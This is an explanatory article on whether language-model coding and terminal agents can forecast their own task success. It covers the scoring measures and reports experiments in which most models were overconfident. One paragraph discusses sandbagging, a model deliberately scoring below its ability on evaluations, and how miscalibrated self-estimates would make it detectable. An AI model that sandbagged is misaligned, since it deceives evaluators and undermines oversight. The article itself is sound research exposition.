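# Overconfidence of language-model agents in forecasting their own task success

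## What a self-forecast is and how it is scored

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a shell, a code editor or a web search and reading the results before it chooses the next step. A self-forecast is the probability that the agent, or another copy of the same model, gives for the agent's success at its task. If these forecasts were trustworthy, people who delegate work to agents could give a task with a 20% forecast to a person before the agent spent any money on it, and accept finished work with a 95% forecast without reviewing it. Most experiments since 2025 have found that the forecasts are too high. How much that matters depends on what the experimenters asked and how they scored the answers.

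### Tasks, trajectories and hidden tests

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a paper on estimating how likely an agent's work is to be right, describes the usual setup. The agent receives an instruction and acts on an environment, which returns an observation after each action. The run stops when the agent declares itself finished or uses up its step budget. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The run also produces a solution, which may be a written answer or a change to the environment, such as a set of edited files. A verifier then marks the solution 1 for success or 0 for failure.

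Anthropic's guidance on evaluating agents distinguishes a task from a trial, which is one attempt at a task. Because a model's output varies between runs, the same agent can pass a task on one trial and fail it on the next. An agent's base rate is the share of tasks it actually completes.

Most of the experiments use programming tasks, since software tests can grade them objectively with little effort. The best-known collection is SWE-bench, which draws on real problem reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. As *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) describes it, the model receives a project's full code (its repository) and the text of a report, and must produce a set of edits (a patch). Two groups of tests then grade the patch. The fail-to-pass tests failed until the project's own developers fixed the problem, and they must now pass. The pass-to-pass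 tests already worked before the fix, and they check that the patch has broken nothing else. The agent does not see the grading tests while it works. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 problems from 41 actively maintained repositories. Many of its problems need changes to several files, and some could take a professional hours or days. When it was released, widely used coding models solved fewer than 45% of the problems in one attempt.

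Strictly, a forecast of success predicts what the grader will record, and even an objective grader can record the wrong result. Anthropic describes a run that failed the evaluation as written although the agent had found a better solution for the user.

### Before, during and after the work

An agent makes an in-advance forecast before it takes any step on the task. It makes a mid-task forecast partway through, estimating the probability that it will eventually succeed given the trajectory so far. It makes an after-the-fact estimate once it has finished the work, still without access to the result.

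A model's forecast rests on different information depending on when the model is asked, even if the question is worded the same way. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on models that reason at length before they answer, argues this for single questions. Confidence stated before the reasoning can only be about whether the model will solve the prompt at all, while confidence stated afterwards is about whether its particular answer is right. A model could therefore reasonably say 40% before and 95% after.

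Studies differ slightly in how they define forecasts made before, during and after a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave their in-advance forecaster the task description and read-only access to the repository. It could search the code and its history but could not run or change anything, because a forecaster that tried out fixes might anchor on its own half-finished solution. They took mid-task forecasts at 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's total steps. That total is known only after the run ends, so a live monitor could not ask for forecasts at exactly these points. For the after-the-fact estimate, the forecaster saw the repository with the finished patch in place.

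Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, instead asked their agents for a forecast after every tool call, with a limit of 70 calls per task. On these long tasks, an agent has therefore already seen the result of one tool call when it makes its first forecast.

### From one answer to a whole run

Asking a model about its own chances predates the current generation of agents. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied question-answering models and distinguished two quantities. P(True) is the probability a model gives that a particular proposed answer is correct. P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, before any answer is proposed. To find the true P(IK), the researchers had the model answer each question 30 times,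 with enough randomness for the answers to differ, and counted the correct ones, so 20 correct answers gave a true P(IK) of about 67%. They tried asking the model for the probability in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments and instead trained a small additional output layer to produce the number. Most of the agent experiments, however, ask in words.

P(IK) depends on the contents of the prompt. When a 52-billion-parameter model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%.

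Kaddour and colleagues extended the idea from questions to whole trajectories and wrote that dependence into the definition. They call the quantity P(IS), "probability that I succeed":

$$P(\mathrm{IS}) := P(\mathrm{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I})$$

Here $M$ is the underlying model, $t$ is the task and $\mathcal{I}$ is the information available when the model is asked, which may be the task description, the code, part of a trajectory or a finished patch. The in-advance forecast, the mid-task forecast and the after-the-fact estimate are all P(IS), each with a different $\mathcal{I}$. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, writes the mid-task version as $c_t \approx P(Y=1 \mid h_t)$, meaning that the confidence $c_t$ at step $t$ should match the probability of final success given the history $h_t$ up to that step.

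Forecasting success over a whole run differs from forecasting whether a single answer is correct. Hathidara notes that a long task allows many valid paths, so several actions may be right at any given step, and only the final outcome supplies a clean label. High confidence in each step also does not justify high confidence in the result. If a task took 20 steps, each with an independent 97% chance of going right, and any mistake caused failure, the agent would succeed 54% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so this calculation is only an illustration. An agent forecasting in advance also has to answer before it knows much of what will decide the outcome, such as what an unopened file contains or what a test prints.

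The true chance of success is also harder to measure for an agent's task than for a trivia question, which a model can quickly answer thirty times. A run in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment could last about 15 minutes, and they scored each forecast against the outcome of a single attempt. One run isn't enough to judge whether a forecast of 60% was right, so all the usual scores are calculated over many tasks.

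### The four measures

The overconfidence gap is the mean forecast minus the base rate, in percentage points. An agent that forecasts 70% on average and completes 40% of its tasks has a gap of +30.

Calibration is more demanding. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. The experimenter sorts the forecasts into groups, or bins, of similar value, finds the distance between the average forecast and the success rate in each bin, and averages the distances with larger bins counting for more:

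$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of forecasts in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of forecasts, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the success rate in a bin and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the bin's mean forecast. ECE is never smaller than the gap. The two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. ECE is larger when forecasts are too high in some bins and too low in others, because those errors offset each other in the gap but not in the ECE. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, found that mean confidence halfway through the run was 77.05% against a success rate of 30.77%. The gap was 46.28 points and the ECE was 0.4629, so practically all of the error was overconfidence.

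The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 or 0:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The score is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets its best expected score only by stating the true probability. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster states a probability of $c$, the expected score is $p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$. The first term comes from the randomness of the task's outcome and does not depend on the forecast. The second term is zero only when $c = p$.

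AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so subtracting 20 points from all of them would not change it.

### Ten tasks, three agents

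Suppose three agents each attempt the same ten tasks, and each completes the same three. Their forecasts differ.

| Agent | Forecasts | Gap (points) | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every task | +50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| B | 90% on the three successes, 70% on the seven failures | +46 | 0.52 | 1.0 | 0.346 |
| C | 30% on every task | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

In Agent A's row, the mean forecast is 80% and the base rate is 30%, a gap of 0.50. All ten forecasts fall into one bin, so the ECE is also 0.50. Each of the 21 pairs of a success and a failure is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.46.

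Agent B scores about as badly on the first two measures and slightly worse on ECE. It forecasts 70% on tasks it always fails, so that bin is 70 points too high, and 90% on tasks it always completes, so that bin is 10 points too low. Its ECE is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52. But B is by far the more useful of the two, because anyone who accepted its work only at forecasts above 80% would accept exactly the three tasks it completes.

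Agent C has no calibration error at all and is useless for choosing between tasks.

Errors in level and errors in ranking are therefore separate, and the Brier score responds to both. For forecasts grouped by value, it equals $b(1-b)$, where $b$ is the base rate, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a term for how well the forecasts separate tasks that succeed from tasks that fail. The score is 0.21 + 0.25 − 0 for A, 0.21 + 0.346 − 0.21 for B, and 0.21 + 0 − 0 for C. B's error is easy to correct, because an overseer with some past results can learn to read B's 70% as "will fail". Reinterpreting A's forecasts cannot bring its score below 0.21, because they contain no information about which tasks will succeed.

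Kadavath and colleagues trained a P(IK) predictor that ranked arithmetic questions well but gave probabilities at the wrong level. When trained only on trivia, it reached an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic questions, with a Brier score of 0.194. Training on arithmetic and other tasks as well raised the AUROC only to 0.987 but cut the Brier score to 0.042.

Agent C's 0.21 is the baseline to beat, because always forecasting the base rate $b$ takes no insight into any single task. That strategy scores $b(1-b)$. The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested on 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks had base rates of 35% (GPT-5.2-Codex), 22% (Gemini 3 Pro) and 27% (Claude Opus 4.5), so constant forecasts would have scored about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The models' best Brier scores, across all the ways of asking before or after the run, were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. The exact base rate is unknown until the tasks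 are done, but an operator with a record of similar work has a fair idea of it. Even without that record, answering 50% to every task would have scored 0.25 and beaten all three models.

Published ECE values depend on how the forecasts are binned. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, as does Hathidara, who uses ten. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of forecasts in each. On the ten tasks above, Kadavath's method would put one task in each bin and raise Agent C's ECE from 0 to 0.42, although its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. With 100 tasks, ten bins would distort ECE less, but the estimate would still be noisy. AUROC is also noisy in small samples. Kaddour and colleagues report one AUROC of 0.62 with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75.

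The other caution applies to mid-task forecasts, because a single run produces many of them. Hathidara warns that an AUROC pooled over all steps can be high because the forecasts reflect how easy the task is, how well the attempt is going, or how close the episode is to its end. Only the second is foresight about the attempt. In his three test environments, two simulated text worlds and a simulated shop, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.86. He proposes comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task and the same step. Barkan and colleagues compute a separate AUROC for each step across all tasks, and carry the last forecast forward for any run that has already finished. This controls for position in the run but still mixes easy and hard tasks.

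### Forecasting one's own run or another's

Researchers ask for self-forecasts in two ways. In the multi-step experiment of Barkan and colleagues, the agent forecasts whether its own run will succeed. The researchers ask for the forecast in the same conversation as the work, give the agent a count of the tool calls used so far, and tell it that its score depends on the accuracy of its estimates, not on whether it succeeds. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, a second instance of the same model forecasts whether the first will succeed. The second instance has its own prompt and receives only the information the researchers pass on.

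Each arrangement has a drawback. An agent forecasting its own run can see the whole trajectory, including doubts it voiced along the way, but up to 70 requests for a probability become part of that trajectory and may change how the agent works. A second instance leaves the run undisturbed and resembles a reviewer that a company might deploy. Experimenters can also vary the information it receives while holding the model's ability fixed. But when it forecasts after the work is done, it judges a patch it did not see being made, so its estimate is more like code review than introspection.

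It is unclear how much either form of forecast depends on self-knowledge, because a model may simply recognise that a task is hard for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of equal size and roughly equal ability, trained on different data. On questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B answered correctly, A's average was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model's average was five to seven points higher on the questions that only it answered correctly, which is some evidence of a small amount of self-knowledge.

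### When forecasting becomes solving

In-advance forecasts on short tasks are also hard to get from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before they reply. A model asked how likely it is to write a given Python function correctly can write and check the function in its hidden reasoning, then report a probability. The reply looks like an in-advance forecast but is an after-the-fact estimate, and no instruction reliably prevents this.

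Barkan and colleagues wanted models to forecast their success before attempting a task. They used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that a model can answer in one reply. Their prompt asked the model not to solve the problem and to respond with only a percentage. For the reasoning models, they also set the reasoning budget to zero so that the percentage had to come before any attempt at the task. They acknowledge as a significant limitation that the results describe these models with their reasoning switched off, which is not how people mostly use them.

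On longer coding tasks, a model cannot work out the solution in its reasoning before it forecasts, because it has not yet read the code it must repair. Barkan and colleagues therefore left reasoning on for some of the models in their experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that require many tool calls. The in-advance forecaster of Kaddour and colleagues comes closer to solving the task first. It can read the whole repository and could draft a complete patch in its reasoning before giving a probability, although it cannot run the patch to see whether it works.

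## Forecasts made before the attempt

Three experiments have compared models' advance forecasts with their actual success on programming and terminal tasks, and every model overestimated its success. The six models in the two more recent experiments did so by 13 to 77 percentage points. The forecasts were also little help in identifying which tasks the models would fail.

### What the models saw and what the researchers asked

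In the BigCodeBench experiment of Barkan and colleagues, each task gave the model a complete description of the Python function to write. The researchers asked the model for its chance of success as a percentage, without a solution. They told it that it might have to solve the problem later, that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake", and that it should think very carefully about its chances. Separately, they had the same model write the function.

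The warning gave a model reason to lower its forecast if it was uncertain. Barkan and colleagues wanted careful estimates but chose not to explicitly instruct the models to avoid overconfidence. They describe only this prompt, so it is unclear how much the warning changed the answers. The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, and all ran with reasoning switched off.

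A forecast about a whole repository involves more unknowns. Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro, where a solution changes 107 lines across 4.1 files on average. Their forecaster had read-only access, so it could form a theory about the bug but not test it.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, gave their models less information. They studied terminal tasks, in which an agent configures systems, repairs code or processes data by typing shell commands. They focused mainly on small models that can run on a consumer device, and tested two with 9 billion parameters each. One was Qwen3.5-9B, and the other was Tmax-9B, which its developers trained from Qwen3.5-9B for terminal work. For comparison they used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. Before each task the model saw only the written instruction, with no access to the machine,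 and replied with a number between 0 and 1. The prompt mentioned no penalty for failure. The researchers asked five times, with some randomness in the sampling, and used the mean as the forecast.

They then ran up to 32 attempts at each task, each in a fresh copy of the environment. Readers can therefore compare a forecast of 88% for one task with how often the model solves it, which they can't do with the single attempts of Kaddour and colleagues.

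### How far the forecasts exceeded success

On the Python tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that every model overestimated its success rate. They ordered the models in each family by general capability, measured as an average score across four benchmarks. The overestimate shrank with each step up in capability among the Claude models but showed no trend among the Llama and GPT models.

A shrinking gap between predicted and actual success rates is weak evidence that a model has become better at judging its own abilities, because the gap also shrinks when a model makes the same forecasts and solves more tasks.

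Overestimates on this scale would also hamper sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its true ability. Suppose a model aims for 40% on a test and believes it can solve 80% of the questions, when it can really solve 50%. It would try to solve half of them and score about 25%. Barkan and colleagues expect that the models they tested would undershoot their targets by enough for evaluators to notice.

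Kaddour and colleagues' forecasters could read the code but still expected 2 to 4.5 times as many successes as the agents achieved. The table gives their results, with the last column showing the Brier score of a forecaster that predicts the base rate for every task.

| Model | Mean forecast | Base rate | Gap (points) | AUROC | Brier | Brier, constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% | +35 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
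| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% | +77 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% | +37 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The expected calibration errors were 0.35, 0.77 and 0.38, almost the same as the gaps, so these models forecast too low in hardly any confidence range.

Gemini 3 Pro's mean forecast of 99% is an extreme case. Forecasting 100% for every task would have produced a gap of 78 points, one more than Gemini's. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the model was reluctant to express any uncertainty, which they treat as a separate fault from miscalibration.

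Suvarna and colleagues found smaller gaps, though their models also solved more of the tasks. Their two benchmarks were TBLite, which has 100 tasks, 40 of them easy, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks, 4 of them easy. Each mean forecast in the table below is the success rate plus the gap, rounded to a whole point.

| Model | TBLite: success | Forecast | Gap | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success | Forecast | Gap |
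|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | +13 | 62% | 77% | +15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | +22 | 32% | 56% | +24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | +38 | 22% | 63% | +41 |

The three models' forecasts on TBLite lie within 9 points of one another, while their success rates differ by 31. The gap between forecast and success rate therefore varies mostly because the success rates do. Tmax-9B shows this most clearly. Its gap is 16 points smaller than that of Qwen3.5-9B, the model it came from, because its success rate is 13 points higher and its mean forecast is 3 points lower.

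### Why the gap widens on harder tasks

From the instructions alone, all three models forecast lower success on the harder tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 than on TBLite. But their forecasts fell less than their success rates did. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate fell by 20 points and its mean forecast by 17, so the gap between them widened by 3 points.

GLM-5.2's mean forecast of 86% on TBLite implied 14 failures per 100 attempts, about half of the 27 that occurred. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, its forecasts implied 23 failures per 100 attempts, about 60% of the 38 that occurred. The other two models' forecasts also accounted for a larger share of their failures on the harder benchmark, but the gaps between their forecast and actual success rates still grew because they failed much more often. If Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts had accounted for the same share of its failures on both benchmarks, its gap would have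 grown from 38 points to about 51 instead of 41.

By the same count, GPT-5.2-Codex expected 30 of its 65 failures per hundred SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 expected 36 of 73. These shares are close to GLM-5.2's on TBLite, although the gaps are almost three times as large. The two experiments used different tasks, prompts and information, so the similar shares do not show that the models are equally good forecasters. They do show that ranking models by gap can be misleading when their base rates are far apart.

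The increase of 2 to 3 points between benchmarks is uncertain. If the difference between forecast and success rate varies by about 30 points from task to task, the mean over 100 tasks has a standard error of about 3 points. All three models showed an increase, but none of the increases is large enough to be convincing alone.

The gap also depends on the harness, the program that passes a model's commands to the machine and returns the output. Suvarna and colleagues compared four harnesses on TBLite. GLM-5.2's success rate ranged from 72.8% to 84.2%, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 25.0% to 43.1%. The forecasting prompt did not mention the harness, so the forecasts would presumably have been the same with all four. If so, GLM-5.2's gap would range from about 2 to 13 points, and Qwen3.5-9B's from about 37 to 55. When a model can't know which tools it will work with, some of its error comes from that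 missing information rather than from poor self-knowledge. Even with the harness from the main experiments, a separate set of three trials put GLM-5.2's success rate at 79.7%, which would halve its gap.

GLM-5.2 is also well short of the best systems now available. Suvarna and colleagues report a top score of 87.4% on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard. A system with that success rate cannot have a gap above 12.6 points on the benchmark, even if it forecasts 100% every time. As models improve on a fixed set of tasks, their gaps will shrink even if they get no better at judging their limits.

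### Whether forecasts pick out the failures

Most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested ranked the Python tasks better than chance, though *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, an earlier abstract of the same work, describes their discrimination as only "somewhat" better than random. More capable Claude models had higher AUROCs, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Solving more tasks does not by itself raise a model's AUROC, so the Claude trend is better evidence of improving self-prediction than the shrinking gap is. Still, most Claude models ranked the tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

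Some of this ranking may reflect general difficulty rather than self-knowledge, as with the older question-answering models. For a later experiment, Barkan and colleagues sorted the same 1,140 tasks by outcome. They found 271 tasks that every model they had tested by then solved and 193 that every model failed. On those 464 tasks, about two-fifths of the benchmark, general difficulty alone was enough to tell successes from failures.

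On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2-Codex had an AUROC of 0.62 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) and Claude Opus 4.5 had an AUROC of 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78). Both intervals include no ability to distinguish successes from failures as well as a useful degree of it. Claude completed 27 tasks and failed 73, which gives 1,971 pairs to compare, but the pairs are not independent because they reuse the same 27 successes.

Even if 0.64 is right, the forecasts would be only modestly useful. Suppose an operator gives Claude only the half of the tasks with the higher forecasts. If the forecasts for successes and for failures follow two bell curves of equal width, Claude's success rate would rise from 27% to about 35%, but the operator would withhold about a third of the tasks Claude could have completed.

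Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC of 0.53 is close to chance. Its mean forecast is so high that nearly all its forecasts must be close to 100%, which leaves very little room for one task to score above another.

Treating matching forecasts from the three models as independent checks would also have badly misled an overseer. With 50% as the cutoff for predicting success, all three models made the same prediction about 87 of the 100 tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Their mean forecasts were 64%, 70% and 99%, so most of the shared predictions must have been that the task would succeed.

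Kaddour and colleagues also print some of the forecasters' reasons. In one case, the forecaster gave a 72% chance of success because the issue was well defined, the error message pointed straight at the problem and the fix followed patterns already in the code. In another, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to the qutebrowser web browser. The forecaster gave 45%, noting that it did not know the exact identifier the browser engine expected and had nowhere to look it up. Both attempts failed. The reasons for the 72% describe how clearly the issue was written, while the reason for the 45% concerns something the agent would need and did not have. Two examples cannot show that the second kind of reasoning is generally more accurate, but they suggest that a forecaster with read-only access could usefully look for information the agent will need but lack.

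The clearest example of a bad forecast for a single task comes from Suvarna and colleagues, who ran repeated attempts. Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 88% chance of solving a Terminal-Bench task called token-auth-websocket, then failed all 32 attempts, which makes any success rate above about 9% implausible. GLM-5.2 also forecast 88%, which was reasonable because it solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts (81%). Qwen3.5-9B's forecast was about 80 points too high, so it cannot have reflected the model's own ability on this task.

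It did better on the mlflow-register task, where it forecast an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 forecast 96% on the same task and solved it 29 times. Suvarna and colleagues chose these two tasks as illustrations and reported the forecasts' gap and Brier score but no AUROC, so it is unclear which task is more typical.

### Comparing the forecasts with a constant

On SWE-Bench Pro, all three models' forecasts before the attempt had worse Brier scores than always forecasting the base rate, by 0.10 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.60 for Gemini 3 Pro.

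The terminal experiment gives a similar result. Suvarna and colleagues computed the Brier score by comparing the mean of the five forecasts for a task with the result of each attempt, 1 or 0, and averaging the squared differences. The scores therefore include the randomness of single attempts, as those of Kaddour and colleagues do, so the same constant forecast is the right comparison. Using each task's success rate instead of single results would have given lower scores. Averaging five forecasts helps the models slightly, because the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the separate squared errors.

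On TBLite, the Brier scores were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and about 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. Always forecasting a model's own success rate would have scored 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24, respectively. GLM-5.2 nearly matched this baseline, and the two small models did clearly worse than theirs.

Much of this shortfall comes from the overall level of the forecasts. Subtracting the gap from every forecast lowers the Brier score by exactly the square of the gap. For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowers the score by 0.37², or 0.14, from 0.34 to 0.20, the same as the constant forecast. GPT-5.2-Codex would score 0.21, better than its constant's 0.23, and Gemini 3 Pro would score 0.18 against 0.17. The three models on TBLite would score about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, each within about 0.01 of its constant. The published figures are rounded, so differences of 0.01 mean little. After this correction, GPT-5.2-Codex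 is the only one of the six with a visible advantage over a constant forecast. The correction can't be made in advance, because the gap is unknown until the tasks are finished.

This is consistent with Claude's AUROC of 0.64, because forecasts can rank tasks better than chance and still gain nothing on the Brier score if they vary from task to task by more than their information justifies. Moving each corrected forecast part of the way towards the base rate would then improve the score. An operator would need a record of past forecasts and results to know how far to adjust them.

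### Comparison with people

None of the three experiments asked human programmers to forecast their own success on the same tasks. Barkan and colleagues say this would be far more expensive for long coding tasks than for quiz questions, and they rely on two earlier studies of short questions. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked people and language models for their confidence before and after answering trivia questions and questions about hand-drawn illustrations. According to Barkan and colleagues, the models typically did as well as people or better, both in the accuracy of their predictions and in telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' AUROCs in that study were similar to those on the Python tasks.

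Weak discrimination is therefore not unique to models, at least on quiz questions. But people who delegate work do not usually choose a forecaster at random. Barkan and colleagues point to evidence that most people are poorly calibrated while a small fraction are quite well calibrated, and suggest that comparing models with the well-calibrated group would be especially informative. For coding, the obvious comparison is a developer who knows the repository, but these experiments did not include one.

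Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared models' confidence before answering multiple-choice questions with findings from the psychology of human confidence. According to Barkan and colleagues, the models' calibration changed less than people's as the questions got harder. The terminal experiment fits that description, since the models' success rates fell by 11 to 23 points from one benchmark to the other while their gaps grew by only 2 or 3. It had no human participants, though, so people might have shown the same pattern on those tasks.

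Both studies also found that many models were more overconfident after answering than before.

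## How coding agents revise their forecasts as they work

A forecast made before the attempt is based on the task description and whatever code the forecaster could read. Once the agent starts opening files, editing them and running tests, each result gives it evidence about whether the attempt will succeed. An agent that forecasts badly in advance could therefore still judge its chances well halfway through, early enough for an operator to stop the run or bring in a person.

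Two experiments have tested how coding agents' confidence in their own success changes as they work. Confidence rose during the run for all of Anthropic's Sonnet models in one experiment and fell for all three models in the other. Neither experiment showed most models getting clearly better at telling successes from failures.

### What a failed test should change

If the right forecast at any step is the probability of eventual success given the history so far, as Hathidara defines it, then Bayes' rule fixes how far a new piece of evidence $e$ should move it:

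$$P(S \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(e \mid S)\,P(S) + P(e \mid F)\,P(F)}$$

$S$ stands for a run that succeeds and $F$ for one that fails. The size of the change in the forecast depends on how much more often the evidence appears in failing runs than in successful ones.

Suppose a well-calibrated agent gives itself a 40% chance of completing its task. It makes its first edit, runs the project's tests, and one of them fails. The table covers this case and some variations, using invented frequencies.

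| Evidence | Share of successful runs that show it | Share of failing runs that show it | Forecast before | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test fails after the first edit | 50% | 80% | 40% | 29% |
| The tests pass after the first edit | 50% | 20% | 40% | 63% |
| After that failure, a repair makes the test pass | 80% | 30% | 29% | 53% |
| After that failure, the repair fails too | 20% | 70% | 29% | 11% |
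| Before any edit, the agent writes a test that reproduces the bug | 70% | 50% | 40% | 48% |

The first failure lowers the forecast by only 11 points, because half of the successful runs also have one. If the agent repairs the fault, its forecast should end up higher than it started. In the last row a test also fails, but that is a good sign, because an agent that can reproduce the bug has probably understood it. A forecaster that treated every failing test as a bad sign would lower its forecast for runs that were going well.

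An agent that passes the tests it runs itself may still fail the task, because it cannot see the tests that decide the result. A conceptually correct change can fail those tests, for instance because the model renamed a method, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs it on new models.

An agent that starts out too optimistic stays that way for a long time. If its initial forecast were 90%, the first failure in the table would lower it to 85% and the failed repair would lower it to 62%. It would take six failures as informative as the first to lower the forecast from 90% to below 40%.

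The example also gives two tests for the experiments. In the first two rows, 68% of all runs get a failure and their forecasts drop to 29%, while 32% get a pass and their forecasts rise to 63%, so the average is still 40%. The first test is therefore that a calibrated forecaster's mean forecast over many tasks should stay at the base rate throughout, though individual forecasts move a long way. The second is that the forecasts for successes and failures should separate, so AUROC should rise. If the forecasts begin too high, the mean should come down, mostly because forecasts fall on the runs that are going to fail.

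### A forecast after every tool call

Barkan and colleagues ran agents on 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out one because of a technical problem. The agents worked on an Ubuntu machine through shell commands and Python, and their budget of 70 tool calls rarely limited them. The researchers told each agent at the start that good calibration about its own abilities was essential, that a task might be easy or impossible, and that 70 calls was more than the task strictly needed.

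After every call, the agent stated its chance of resolving the issue with the calls it had left. After it submitted its edits, the researchers asked it for the chance that those edits had resolved the issue.

The comparison covered ten systems, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, counting the same model with different reasoning settings as separate systems. Four had reasoning switched on: o1, GPT-5.1 at medium effort, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5.

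Most of the ten models' forecasts did not improve as the agents became familiar with their tasks, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. Every Sonnet model's mean forecast rose during the run. Because each model's success rate over the 499 tasks is fixed, its overconfidence gap grew by the same amount as its mean forecast. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, was the only one whose gap shrank substantially, and all ten models remained overconfident.

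Four of the ten (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off) had significantly higher AUROCs for the estimate after submission than for the forecast after the first tool call. A large improvement in the other six would probably have shown up, because with 499 tasks, if about half succeed, the 95% interval around an AUROC extends roughly 0.05 either side. In the experiment on 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, it extends 0.12 or more.

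The Sonnet models' AUROCs rose in the early steps and then fell below their starting values. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to the models' confidence growing quickly on tasks they would eventually solve and slowly on tasks they would eventually fail. The following invented example, with three successes and three failures, shows how this makes AUROC rise and then fall.

| Stage | Forecasts on successes | Forecasts on failures | Mean forecast | Gap (points) | AUROC |
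|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first call | 80, 70, 60 | 75, 65, 60 | 68% | +18 | 0.61 |
| Early in the run | 95, 90, 85 | 90, 75, 70 | 84% | +34 | 0.83 |
| Late in the run | 95, 95, 90 | 95, 95, 90 | 93% | +43 | 0.50 |

Early on, forecasts rise faster in runs that will succeed than in runs that will fail. The forecasts in successful runs then have almost no room left to rise, and those in failing runs catch up. The gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate grows at every stage, even while the forecasts are getting better at separating successes from failures. If real runs behave this way, an operator would learn more from how fast an agent's confidence rose than from the level it finally reached. Some of the early improvement in separating successes from failures may only reflect easy tasks, which an agent can recognise within a few calls.

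The researchers carried forward the last forecast each finished run made while working, so their value for step 70 covers every task. The late fall therefore does not come from finished runs dropping out of the comparison.

Several Sonnet models significantly improved their AUROCs when asked to reflect on their edits after submission, although none ended significantly above its value at step 1. No new test results had come back since the last forecast during the run, so the agents already had the information that separated good runs from bad ones but had not fully used it in their earlier forecasts. When asked about their chance of success with the remaining calls, agents could also count on fixing problems later, which was no longer possible after submission. This difference might explain the improvement, but the experiment did not test it.

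Barkan and colleagues had also expected reasoning models to do better, because training in reasoning might encourage calibrated confidence and changes of course. Those models did about as well as the others or worse, in both overconfidence and discrimination. GPT-5.1's AUROC improved step by step with reasoning off but not at medium reasoning effort, though o1, also a reasoning model, did improve. Models that solved more tasks typically discriminated no better.

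### Forecasts at three checkpoints

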